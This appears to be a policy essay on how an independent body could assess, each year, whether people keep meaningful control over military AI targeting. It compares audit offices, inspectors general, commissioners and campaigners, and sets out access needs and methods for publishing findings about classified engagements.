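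Since 2017, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has overseen how intelligence agencies, police forces and other public bodies use powers such as interception. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the commissioner to report annually to the prime minister, who must publish it but may withhold sensitive passages. The report includes figures on warrants and accounts of errors, which public bodies must disclose to the commissioner.

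The commissioner inherited this practice from earlier oversight bodies. One of them recorded about 1,200 errors in acquiring about 760,000 items of communications data in its report for 2015, or roughly one error for every 630 items. This rate does not show how widely the harm varies. A wrong digit in an internet address may produce useless data or send police to an innocent family's home. The reports therefore describe serious errors separately, and an assessment of military AI should do the same for strikes that nearly hit a school.

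Even a judge with access to secret files depends partly on what agencies disclose. In February 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, about serious failings in how it stored and deleted intercepted data. A tribunal later found that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014, so several years of inspections and annual reports had missed the problem. Once the commissioner knew, he could do more than publicize the failings, because judges in his office must approve most of MI5's interception warrants.

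### A yearly report without official access

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published the *Landmine Monitor* since 1999. The report assesses how well countries follow the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and also covers countries outside the treaty. Its researchers use governments' treaty reports, news, casualty records and information from people who clear mines or treat survivors.

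The 2025 edition recorded at least 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war in 2024. This is a minimum because many casualties in war zones go unrecorded. A year-to-year increase may mean that there were more casualties or that more hospitals kept records.

The treaty's parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty and the wider campaign deserve much of the credit, and the *Monitor*'s own effect is hard to isolate. But the *Monitor* makes violations harder to ignore by recording them every year, along with governments' replies. In 2013, after journalists and campaigners investigated, Yemen admitted that its forces had broken the treaty in 2011.

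The *Monitor* does not need a government's permission to continue. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently left the treaty and no longer have to file reports under it, but campaigners can still report on them. This freedom leaves the *Monitor* reliant on donations, some of them from governments it assesses.

Campaigners would find human control much harder to monitor than a ban on mines. Someone who finds a banned mine can photograph it, and whether it breaks the treaty is nearly a yes-or-no question. A crater does not show whether an officer had eight minutes or 20 seconds to check the target. A *Monitor* for military AI could track policies, known systems and suspicious strikes, but it could not estimate how often officers catch the software's mistakes.

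### Why some reports last and some change conduct

The table includes the short-lived count under the 2016 order alongside the five reports, because listing only reports that lasted would make yearly reporting look easier than it is.

| Report | Basis | Author | Pressure to respond | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on weapons | Statute | Congress's auditors | Recommendations need a reply | 24 editions |
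| Count under the 2016 order | Presidential order | Director of National Intelligence | None beyond publicity | Two releases |
| Section 1057 on civilian casualties | Statute with an end date | The Pentagon | Questions from Congress | Still running, but late |
| Section 702 assessments | Statute | Justice Department and ODNI | A court approves the rules; Congress renews the power | At least 29 editions, with long delays |
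| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Statute | Senior judge | Judges approve most warrants | Yearly since 2017 |
| *Landmine Monitor* | None | Campaigners | Publicity and treaty meetings | Yearly since 1999 |

Six cases can't prove what makes a report last, but the American casualty counts are a useful comparison because they cover similar events. One president created the count for strikes outside war zones, and the next ended it by executive order. Section 1057 has survived that same president's two terms because only Congress can repeal it. A statute gives less protection if it has an end date. The duty that replaced the cancelled count ended in 2022, and the section 1066 lists of autonomous weapons will end in 2029.

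A report required by law can continue to appear even if its quality declines. Section 1057 still requires the Pentagon to publish a count of deaths, but the Pentagon also decides how many people look for them. GAO and the British commissioner are better placed because the organisations they assess do not write the conclusions. A law establishing an assessment of human control should fix the main counting rules, require a list of undecided cases and protect the assessor's budget.

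The duty to reply seems weaker than its supporters might hope. Pentagon officials answered the inspector general's report on civilian harm, but they only partly agreed with its recommendations and offered no adequate plan, so the inspector general classed every recommendation as unresolved. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* called on Congress to act. A published refusal is still useful because legislators and voters can see who refused to do what.

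The clearest improvement in conduct came at the FBI, where officials faced pressure beyond the reports themselves. Congress could have let the surveillance power expire, and a court had to approve the rules for using it. It's hard to separate the effect of the assessments from that of the reforms, the court and the politics, but the combination appears to have worked. Military AI mostly lacks similar pressure, since approvals under Directive 3000.09 do not expire. The three-year limit in the Coons-Reed bill would create it if officials had to consider the latest assessment before renewing a weapon's verification.

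## Who could produce the assessment and what access they need

The people who know most about how a force uses AI work for the defence ministry, so they would be assessing themselves. Other candidates are more independent but have less access. The table compares eight candidates, with a real example of each. The ratings are rough, and most are based on American and British law.

| Candidate and example | Independence | Access | Technical skill | Power to publish | Protection from dismissal and cuts |
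|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry (Pentagon report on civilian casualties) | None | Widest | High | Wide, but it chooses the wording | Minister controls staff and money |
| Inspector general (the Pentagon's) | Partial | Wide, but the secretary can block some audits | Moderate | Good, except for secret material | President can dismiss |
| Test office (the Pentagon's) | Partial | Everything it needs for testing | High | Must give Congress an unclassified report | President can dismiss; secretary has cut staff |
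| National audit office (GAO) | Strong | Wide, but weaker for intelligence | Good | Good, once the ministry has marked what is sensitive | 15-year term; Congress sets the budget |
| Parliamentary committee (House Armed Services Committee) | Strong towards the ministry, weak towards parties | Mostly what the ministry sends | Low | Good, through open hearings | Members answer to voters |
| Commissioner (Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner) | Strong | Wide, including companies | Depends on staff | Prime minister may withhold passages | Removal normally needs a vote of Parliament |
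| International body (chemical weapons inspectors) | Strong | Whatever a treaty grants | Can be high | Members decide | Members pay the bills |
| Campaigners and universities (Airwars, which tracks civilian harm) | Strong towards the ministry | Public evidence and leaks | Varies | Complete | Donors can withdraw |

### Watchdogs inside the Pentagon

A ministry that wrote the assessment alone would control its rules and staffing, the same freedom that weakened the Pentagon's casualty reports. The Pentagon's inspector general is a more promising choice. No member of the armed forces can hold the post, and the office has already criticised the department's work on civilian harm. But under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the defence secretary can stop an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he decides this is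 necessary for national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell congressional committees, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them his reasons.

The secretary of defense could halt an inspector general's assessment of the secretary's own forces because it would need access to plans and intelligence, which make up much of an engagement record. The law that allows this doesn't require anyone to tell the public. A president can also replace the inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's.

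The test office has better access within its own field. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives the office's director all the department's records that he considers necessary for his duties, and lets him send observers to operational tests. His yearly report must discuss waivers of testing requirements, and he can issue it without the military services' comments if they miss his deadline. But his duties concern testing, so this access probably doesn't extend to combat records. The same law entitles him to "sufficient professional staff", but this did not prevent the cuts described earlier.

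The office's power to publish is also weaker than it seems. Annual reports disappeared from its website in July 2026, but POGO, a Washington watchdog group, found the files still online in mid-August and said only the links had been removed. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. POGO says a separate statute requires the department to post its reports to Congress on a public website. If so, that statute might also cover the section 1066 lists of autonomous weapons, unless an exception applies.

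Both offices would be good suppliers of evidence, but the secretary has too much power over them for either to write the verdict.

### An audit office or a commissioner

Outside the ministry, the choice between a national audit office and a specialised commissioner is close. GAO's advantage is that it could start now. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* and the section that follows it, GAO can evaluate a government programme on its own initiative, and must do so when a committee with jurisdiction asks. The first American assessment would therefore need a committee letter rather than a new law. A committee request would probably matter in practice, since about 95% of GAO's work comes from congressional mandates and requests, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Chief*.

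If the Pentagon withholds a record, GAO can enforce its request in steps:

1. GAO writes to the secretary, who has 20 days to respond.
2. If GAO still can't inspect the record, it can file a report with the president, the budget director, the attorney general, the secretary and Congress.
3. After another 20 days, it can sue.

Forty days is tolerable for a yearly assessment, though a lawsuit might last longer than the year under review. A bigger problem is that GAO can't sue over some of the most useful records. One exception covers activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and targeting software relies largely on intelligence. Another applies if the president or budget director certifies that a record falls into certain protected categories, such as internal advice, and that disclosing it would substantially impair the government's operations. Legal reviews of weapons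 count as internal advice. The Pentagon may still be required to give GAO these records, but GAO couldn't force it to.

GAO is also under budget pressure. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut its budget by 48%, which its head at the time, Gene Dodaro, said would mean losing at least 2,200 people. Congress kept the budget roughly level instead, but FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that almost 200 employees left after the funding fights, and that the information technology group was among the worst affected. That group seems to look after GAO's own computers, which an assessor would need to store classified records.

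An acting head took over GAO on 30 December 2025, after Dodaro retired. President Trump's nominee for the 15-year term is Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that Ueland promised to be nonpartisan at a Senate hearing in November 2026, but Senator Gary Peters said the budget office had refused to cooperate with GAO audits during Ueland's time there. By law, a ten-member commission recommends at least three candidates. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* reports that two former heads of GAO objected because the Senate committee's chairman had asked for nominees to go to him instead. A 15-year term protects an auditor from the next few presidents, whether that auditor is independent or compliant.

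A commissioner could have stronger powers of access. Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the judges who oversee surveillance carry out whatever inspections and audits they consider appropriate for their work. Officials and telecoms companies must give them the documents they require and, where necessary, access to computer systems. A similar law for military AI could impose these duties on the companies that build targeting software, whatever their contracts say.

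One risk is that a government creates a commissioner but denies the office the resources it needs. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes expanding the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, or creating a new body to oversee national security AI. The existing board illustrates this risk. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and vacancies on its five-member board had often stopped it from operating. Since its creation, it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups.

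A small office could still manage the work if it hired the right people. If two analysts each spent two days on each of 300 sampled engagements, the reviews would take 1,200 working days, or about six people for a year. Interviews, visits and software checks might triple the staff to 18. Several would have to be engineers who can rerun a model, and others should have worked in targeting, preferably not in the units they assess.

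In the United States, GAO is probably the better choice for the first few years, because its auditors are experienced and it has a record of publishing reports on named weapons. In Britain, the National Audit Office mainly examines whether the government spends money well, so a commissioner would fit the task better. Either country could write a commissioner's powers into law and let the audit office check the commissioner's methods.

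### Committees and international inspectors

Parliamentary committees are better at ordering an assessment than at producing one. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in December 2024 a bipartisan House task force urged the House Armed Services Committee to take a lead role in hearings on AI in national security, while recognising that not all lawmakers are AI experts. A committee can make a minister explain a bad result in public, and members with security clearance can read the secret version. But members are unlikely to read 300 engagement records, and a majority may be lenient towards a government of its own party.

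Readers in other countries would find the assessment most convincing if an international body wrote it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect declared sites because its members joined a treaty that lets inspectors in. No such treaty exists for military AI. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) reports that 54 states supported a non-binding declaration, developed by the United States in 2023, as of September 2024. Under the declaration, states should ensure that their own "relevant defense personnel" can audit how military AI was developed, which leaves the checking to the armed forces.

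### Eight kinds of access

Whoever writes the assessment will need the items in the next table. Clearance levels vary by country and system. A "compartment" is an extra restriction on information about a particular source or programme, and even people with a high clearance need separate permission to see it. The last column describes the United States unless it names another country. That column leaves out the ministry, which can generally obtain all eight items, although its contracts may limit what it gets from companies.

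| Item | Who holds it | Likely clearance | Who else can obtain it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | Ministry's AI office; each service | None for some systems, secret or higher for others | Inspector general, GAO; committees receive partial lists |
| Approval files and legal reviews | Senior officials, procurement offices, military lawyers | Often secret | Inspector general; GAO, but it may be unable to enforce a request for legal advice |
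| Test data | Test ranges, programme offices, companies | Often secret | Test office, inspector general, GAO |
| Engagement records | Units, commands, sometimes companies | Secret or top secret, plus compartments | Inspector general, unless the secretary objects; GAO, but it may be unable to enforce a request |
| Software versions | Companies, programme offices | Same as the system, plus a confidentiality agreement | Test office, inspector general and GAO, if the ministry has copies |
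| Rules of engagement | Commands | Usually secret | Inspector general, unless the secretary objects; GAO, usually through negotiation |
| Interviews with operators | Operators and their commanders | Same as the system they use | Inspector general, GAO; German and British commissioners within their remits |
| Unannounced visits | Base and unit commanders | Whatever the room requires | German commissioner; British commissioner on welfare |

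Campaigners, universities and international bodies have no right to see the classified items. They can interview operators who volunteer, but operators who discuss secrets may be breaking the law.

Assessors need the full inventory first because they can't draw a fair sample from an incomplete list. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones. GAO later closed its recommendation for a plan to complete the inventory because the department had produced a roadmap. The roadmap did not itself complete the inventory, and in February 2026 officials still thought their count was too low.

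Rules of engagement tell a unit when it may use force. An assessor who can't read them may know that an officer approved a strike based on one source of intelligence, but not whether the rules required two. An enemy who knew the rules could exploit them, for example by hiding equipment where they forbid attacks. That is a strong reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an assessor with the right clearance.

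Security clearances can delay an assessment even when nobody refuses access. If an assessor hires 20 people in January and half of them wait nine months for clearance, the office has the equivalent of 12 or 13 people for the year. A ministry that vets the people assessing it can use such delays to slow their work, so the law should set a deadline for clearances or assign the vetting to another agency.

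Unannounced visits let an assessor see an ordinary shift, including any shared logins or a second screen that nobody has switched on. Germany has allowed such visits for decades. According to the German parliament, the Bundestag, its commissioner for the armed forces can visit any military agency without notice and demand records from the defence minister. The Bundeswehr's *The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces* adds that the commissioner visits missions abroad and speaks directly with soldiers. The commissioner protects soldiers' basic rights and helps parliament scrutinise the forces. This scrutiny might cover human control over AI, though the office would need technical staff to examine it.

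Britain now has a similar post. Polly Miller-Perkins, a former air commodore, became the first Armed Forces Commissioner on 30 March 2026, according to the government's *Independent champion for Armed Forces appointed as new team stands up*. Under the *Armed Forces Commissioner Act 2025*, she can enter bases, ships, aircraft and tents, watch people work, copy documents and question anyone there. Within the United Kingdom, she can arrive without notice if giving notice would defeat the purpose of the visit. But the defence secretary can restrict a visit on grounds of national security or safety. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, published by the UK Parliament, a minister also discusses how the head of a site could keep her out in extraordinary circumstances.

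Her investigations must concern the welfare of service personnel or their families, so she can't carry out a general assessment of military AI. She might still be able to examine a targeting cell where officers handle 150 cases a shift and can't sleep afterwards, because the act largely lets her decide what affects welfare. She could then report how long officers had for each decision, although the minister could remove that figure before publication.

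### Evidence held by companies

One recommendation in a system like Maven may depend on several companies. Besides Palantir and Anthropic, Maven's suppliers have included Elon Musk's xAI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said so in a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI, and said the platform had helped deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If one of those strikes went wrong, the military might have a record of the military officer's approval, Palantir the screen layout, and another company the exact version of the model. Engineers can't rerun the recommendation if that company has since deleted the old version.

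American auditors can't simply demand what a company holds. According to the U.S. Code, GAO can subpoena a private company's record only if it already has a right to see it, by law or by agreement. Government contracts often let auditors examine records, but mainly to check costs, and a company could argue that such a clause doesn't cover a model's logs. New contracts should therefore:

- give the ministry ownership of all operational logs, in a format that others can read;
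- require the company to keep every model version used in operations for several years, in working order;
- name the outside assessor, as well as the ministry, as someone who may inspect logs and models;
- apply the same duties to subcontractors;
- require notice of each update, with its test results.

ARI proposes that companies also disclose known failure modes, representative training data and appropriate uses before they win a contract. An assessor could then check whether the force used the software in conditions where the company had warned it might fail.

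Companies sometimes try to limit military use in their own terms, but the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why these terms can't replace public oversight. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI.

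A federal court found one such designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court upheld another, on a different legal basis, in September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying the September ruling "completely validates" its position, and reports that Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review. Whichever side was right, a ministry that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, citizens would have had a promise in a contract but no report on whether it was kept.

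### Evidence held by allies

Intelligence services usually share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. Suppose 40 of the 300 sampled engagements rest partly on an ally's intelligence, and the ally refuses to let the assessor read it. The assessor should report those 40 separately, just as it should report records lost to jamming.

The assessor can still learn something about them. The force's logs show whether the officer opened the ally's report, when, and for how long, and the assessor can check this without reading the report. The ally's watchdog could also read the report and confirm a few agreed points, such as the date of the intelligence and whether it mentioned civilians. Oversight bodies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already meet in a joint council, but mainly to compare methods. Sharing findings on individual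 strikes would require a new agreement, and governments would be wise to negotiate it before a war.

Joint campaigns also need a rule for which country counts each strike. Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran. If one country's analysts propose a target and another country's aircraft hits it, each country's assessor might leave the strike for the other to count. The country whose officer authorised the strike could count it, while the other reports how it chose the target.

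### Inspectors inside, critics outside

No single candidate has both full access and complete freedom to publish, so the work is best divided. An official body should inspect the records, interview operators and publish its counting rules, sample sizes and results. Outsiders should then try to disprove the results by redoing the arithmetic and comparing them with their own lists of strikes, wreckage and court documents. Universities could repeat the operator tests on an unclassified copy of the software. Outsiders can also preserve what the official body publishes, as POGO did when it archived the test office's reports.

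Outsiders could test whether the official list of AI-assisted engagements is complete. Suppose campaigners give the assessor 25 strikes that they suspect involved AI. The assessor checks the underlying records and finds that 6 didn't involve AI, 15 did and are on the force's list, and 4 did but are missing from it. The list omits 4 of the 19 relevant strikes, or 21%. Campaigners don't choose strikes at random, so the share for the whole force could be quite different, but the assessor would know that the list it sampled from was incomplete. It could publish these totals without confirming which strikes used AI. A duty to answer such submissions within a fixed time would prevent an official body from ignoring them.

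Defence officials could reasonably object that the assessment would duplicate existing oversight and that every inspection takes officers away from their work. The Pentagon already answers to an inspector general, a test office, GAO, its own lawyers and several committees. GAO's October 2026 audit specifically covered military AI. The U.S. Code also requires the inspector general to coordinate with the services' inspectors to avoid duplication.

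But none of these bodies appears to have the regular job of checking engagement records to see whether people were in control. The test office examines weapons on the range, lawyers review them before fielding, and the October audit covered how projects apply the Pentagon's tenets. An assessor could reuse their test results, legal conditions and survey answers, and collect only the missing information, mostly evidence of actual use. The objection is stronger against creating a new agency where a capable audit office already exists. Congress could reduce the burden by giving GAO the task and merging the yearly lists of autonomous weapons into the same report, while keeping the 30-day notices of waivers.

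## Publishing findings about classified operations

Citizens mostly need to know how their armed forces behaved, and an assessor can usually report that without explaining how a weapon works or where it will go next. A ministry may still conclude that it can't publish anything about how its officers use AI in war, because some of what an assessor reads, such as the last moment at which an operator can abort a strike, could help an enemy kill people.

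### What has to stay secret

The table pairs information that a force has good reason to protect with a finding on the same subject that the assessor could publish.

| Keep secret | Why | Publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor limits, such as the fog in which a camera fails | An enemy could move in those conditions | Whether the force tested the weapon in conditions like those of its missions |
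| Reaction times | An enemy could time its jamming | Share of sampled decisions in which people had the time they needed |
| Target lists | The people on them would hide | Share of sampled targets that officers checked against a second source |
| Rules of engagement | An enemy could shelter where the rules forbid attacks | Share of sampled decisions that followed the rules |
| Current locations | An enemy could attack the unit | Region and year, once the unit has moved |

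The standard, the assessor's method, the overall failure rate and the ministry's response to last year's advice need little or no protection. The same is true of the numbers of approvals, refusals and waivers. Section 1066 already requires the Pentagon to give the U.S. Congress lists of these in unclassified form, and a count reveals less than a list. New Zealand's security intelligence service (NZSIS) publishes figures as low as one and zero. Its *Our annual reports* records one successful application for a "Type 2" intelligence warrant and no "very urgent authorisations" by the director-general. Those authorisations resemble waivers because they let the service act before completing the normal procedure.

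The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, gives the most detailed guidance on what to publish and what to withhold. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres wrote the principles after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. They are non-binding advice to lawmakers. Under them, a government may withhold information about the capabilities and use of its weapons, its intelligence sources and its current operations. It must first show a real risk of significant harm, which does not include embarrassment, and that risk must outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

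The principles call for governments to publish the laws and regulations that authorise the state to kill, including interpretations that officials treat as authoritative. Rules of engagement are a difficult case because, read literally, this might cover some of them. Governments could sensibly publish the general requirement, for example that an officer must personally judge each strike on a building, and keep tactical details secret, such as the distance at which a ship may fire on an approaching boat. American surveillance law already treats some interpretations this way. According to the text on govinfo, the director of national intelligence must review significant decisions of the surveillance courts for declassification. An assessor's rulings on what "appropriate" judgment means should be treated similarly.

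### Techniques that governments already use

The simplest arrangement is a public report with a classified annex for cleared readers. Section 1066 allows this for the yearly lists of autonomous weapons, but Congress did not limit what the Pentagon can move into the annex. A law on human control should name the items that must stay in the public report, because otherwise the unflattering ones may all end up in the annex.

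Readers with security clearance can still follow up on findings the public can't see. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, nine parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, published a report on international partnerships in December 2023 with some of its recommendations redacted. A year later the committee received an update on those recommendations, according to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025).

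Auditors can also write a secret report and then publish a version without the sensitive parts. GAO did this with an audit of the Pentagon's AI strategies, inventory and internal cooperation. It issued the sensitive report in February 2022 and the public one on 30 March, so the extra step took two months at most. All seven recommendations are public, and GAO has updated their status online ever since, so anyone can see how the Pentagon responded. Six are closed. The seventh, about each office's responsibilities, is still open. In August 2026, officials expected to finish the work by April 2027, five years after the audit. A weakness is that the Pentagon, as the subject of the audit, decided which information was sensitive.

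For some subjects, publishing totals or ranges is enough. ODNI has published statistics on secret surveillance every year since 2014, including in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*. American companies may publish the number of secret surveillance orders they receive, but only in ranges. Under the U.S. Code's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders*, the ranges are 1,000, 500 or 250 wide in a half-yearly report and 100 wide in a yearly one, depending on how the company combines its categories.

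Ranges suit large totals better than small samples. "0–99 failures" in a sample of 300 could mean a failure rate anywhere from zero to 33%. A range works well for a force's total number of engagements, since the exact figure might show how intensely it is fighting. If the assessor publishes a failure rate of 2% and a total of "10,000 to 20,000 engagements", readers can estimate roughly 200 to 400 failures. The Tshwane Principles similarly favour disclosing the "general size and scope" of military action.

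Many secrets become less dangerous to publish over time, but the usual American delay is far too long for a yearly report. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the US classification system, refers to automatic declassification at 25, 50 and 75 years. Under the Tshwane Principles, officials who classify information should specify a date, condition or event that ends the secrecy. An event often suits software better than a date. For example, the assessor could release details of a failure once the force has replaced the software version that caused it. There should also be a fixed review after, say, 18 months, because otherwise a ministry could keep a finding secret by never fixing the fault.

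Redaction is the most familiar technique and probably the easiest to abuse, so the rules for it matter. The Intelligence and Security Committee requires agencies to show how publication would cause damage. If the committee rejects a redaction request and the agency still expects serious damage, the head of the agency must argue the case before the committee in person. The committee marks each redaction with three asterisks.

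Canada requires more explanation. Under the Parliament of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017), the prime minister can order a similar committee to remove harmful information from a report, but the revised version must state how much was changed and why. In NSICOP's *Special Report on Foreign Interference in Canada's Democratic Processes and Institutions* (2024), the committee replaced some passages with summaries in square brackets. In an example given in Defence Report's *Canada's Electoral Foreign Interference Report in Summation*, the summary states that a deleted paragraph described Pakistani interference in Canadian politics. The only reason given for the deletion is that the paragraph contained "injurious or privileged information", which could mean a spy's identity or a lawyer's advice. An assessor of military AI should give a narrower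 reason for each cut, such as "reaction time" or "ally's intelligence".

A cleared reviewer can also tell the public whether a secret document deserves their trust. After the 2017 terrorist attacks in Britain, MI5 and the police wrote nine classified reviews totaling 1,150 pages. Anderson (2017), a senior lawyer, published an unclassified assessment of them. In *2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take*, Anderson (2019) reported that 63% of the 104 resulting recommendations were complete and another 22% were on track, although most of them remained secret. He also disclosed that he had examined one subject too sensitive to name, so readers knew something was missing. To avoid censoring himself, he submitted a fairly full draft and left further cuts to others.

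An assessor could ask such a reviewer for a signed statement that the public text gives a fair impression of the secret one. The choice of reviewer would matter a lot. Anderson had been closely involved in the original reviews, the home secretary had appointed him, and he worked without a team. He could judge whether the agencies were making a serious effort, but acknowledged that he lacked the tools to evaluate the full effects of their reforms.

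### Six failures in 300 engagements

The invented force described earlier had six failures in a random sample of 300 engagements. Its classified annex might include this table, which adds some more invented details.

| System | Reviewed | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software, main headquarters | 210 | 3 | Officers on night shifts approved targets without opening a second source |
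| Targeting software, forward headquarters | 54 | 1 | A no-strike entry reached the screen 40 minutes late |
| Ships' automatic guns | 24 | 0 | |
| Petrel attack drone | 12 | 2 | Jamming blocked the abort command in the last nine seconds |
| All | 300 | 6 | |

The minister needs all of this, but it would also be useful to an enemy, especially the last column. Even without that column, the table would show that the Petrel failed in 2 of 12 engagements (17%), compared with 4 of 288 (1.4%) for all other weapons combined. An enemy would then know which weapon to probe for weaknesses. If only one squadron flies the Petrel, the table would also identify the unit.

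The assessor has to merge the Petrel row with another. If the row were left blank, a reader could calculate its figures by subtracting the other rows from the total.

| Type of system | Reviewed | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support software | 264 | 4 | 1.5% |
| Autonomous weapons | 36 | 2 | 5.6% |
| All | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |

An enemy can't tell from this table alone whether the drone or the ships' guns failed. The assessor can also merge the causes into two groups. In three cases people skipped a check they could have made, and in the other three they lacked the information or means to prevent the failure. Citizens would still learn that people could have prevented half of the failures.

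Merging hides the drone's 17% failure rate in a combined rate of 5.6%. A citizen can't see that one weapon may be much worse than the rest, and a legislator without clearance won't know to ask about it. With only 12 records, the drone's true failure rate could be from about 5% to 45%, so the merged rate might be roughly right for the drone or far too low. The assessor could add that one system performed much worse than the others and that the minister and a cleared committee know which. This would give an enemy a small hint if the force has 40 systems and a larger one if it has four. Once the force has repaired or withdrawn the Petrel, the assessor could publish its row.

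The assessor should set the rule for merging rows before seeing the results. For example, the rule might require each published row to cover at least 30 engagements and more than one unit. Without a fixed rule, a ministry could ask to merge only the rows that look bad.

### Harmless facts that add up

The merged table is safe only as long as nobody publishes the missing piece. Suppose the navy proudly tells parliament that the assessor reviewed 24 engagements by its automatic guns and found no failures. The navy has revealed nothing harmful about its guns. But if defence magazines have reported that the guns and the Petrel are the force's only autonomous weapons, anyone can do the subtraction:

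**36 − 24 = 12 drone engagements, and 2 − 0 = 2 drone failures**

Facts from different sources can combine in the same way. The ministry's published standard might give officers eight minutes to check a building, and a recruitment page might list ten officers for each eight-hour shift. Together they have 4,800 minutes, enough for 600 checks. An enemy who can make the software produce more than 600 recommendations in a shift, perhaps with cheap decoys, then knows roughly when the officers will have to start skipping checks or leaving targets unreviewed. Here the number of officers is easier to withhold, because citizens need the eight-minute standard to judge the results.

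Anderson warns that terrorists and hostile states read public reports carefully to infer their opponents' strengths and weaknesses. An assessor should therefore keep a list of everything already public on the subject, including ministers' answers in parliament and earlier editions of the assessment. Before publication, someone who has seen only the public material should try to work out the secrets.

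A ministry could misuse this argument, since almost any fact might reveal a secret when combined with others. The Tshwane Principles offer a way to limit such misuse, because they require anyone who wants to withhold information to give specific reasons. Here, the ministry should have to name the other facts, the secret the combination would reveal and the harm that would follow. It could easily do this for the navy's 24 engagements but would struggle to for the total number of waivers.

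### Who has the last word

Assessors and ministries will sometimes disagree about a passage, and existing laws often give the government the final say. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can publish a report only after the prime minister confirms that nothing in it would harm the agencies' work, or after the committee removes the harmful material. In Canada, the prime minister can order cuts to the equivalent committee's reports after consulting its chair. American classification disputes can go to an appeals panel, but ISOO describes the panel as a presidential body that supports the president's authority over secrets.

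The British government accepted a different rule for one set of papers in February 2026. The House of Commons had demanded documents about Lord Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to the United States, and the Intelligence and Security Committee was to consider those that might harm national security or international relations. Officials confirmed in writing that the committee alone would decide whether to publish these documents and that the prime minister could not overrule it, according to the committee's *Press Notice* (2026). On 5 March the committee approved a proposed redaction to one document. One ruling is thin evidence, but it doesn't suggest that cleared legislators will publish secrets recklessly.

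Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog* reports that the committee wanted ministers to ask Parliament before withholding information on grounds other than national security. A law on military AI should cover every ground for secrecy, because a ministry that loses an argument about national security may claim commercial confidentiality instead.

The Tshwane Principles would give the oversight body the final decision on publication, after the institution under review has had a chance to raise concerns. They would also let the legislature publish any information under its own procedures. The commissioner of Canada's Foreign Interference Commission, a public inquiry, had a similar role. The public versions of the commission's secret interview summaries contain the evidence whose disclosure, in the commissioner's opinion, would not harm the critical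 interests of Canada or its allies.

Deadlines matter almost as much as the final decision. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) sent a report on Iran to the prime minister on 27 March 2025 and asked for a reply within ten days. It published the report 15 weeks later, on 10 July. By then the evidence was almost two years old, because the inquiry had stopped taking it in August 2023 (Intelligence and Security Committee, *Press Notice*, 2025). Part of that gap was due to an election, which left Britain without the committee for more than six months.

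A workable procedure for military AI could combine parts of these systems:

1. The ministry has 30 days to request cuts. For each one, it states the type of secret, the likely harm, and the date or event that will end the need for secrecy.
2. The assessor accepts or rejects each request, and a senior commander can argue in person against a rejection.
3. A judge or a cleared committee settles the remaining disputes within another 30 days.
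4. The report comes out on a fixed date, with any undecided passages marked as undecided.
5. The assessor publishes the number of cuts that the ministry requested and the number it obtained.

The last step has a precedent in Canada, where the committee's annual report must include how many times ministers refused it information or blocked a review on national security grounds. If a country insists on letting a minister overrule the judge or committee, the assessor should also publish how many times that happened.

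### Failures that may have broken the law

Merging rows to protect a unit from an enemy can also help the unit escape justice. If one of the Petrel's two failures killed patients in a clinic, the public table would count that failure in the figure "2" but not mention the deaths.

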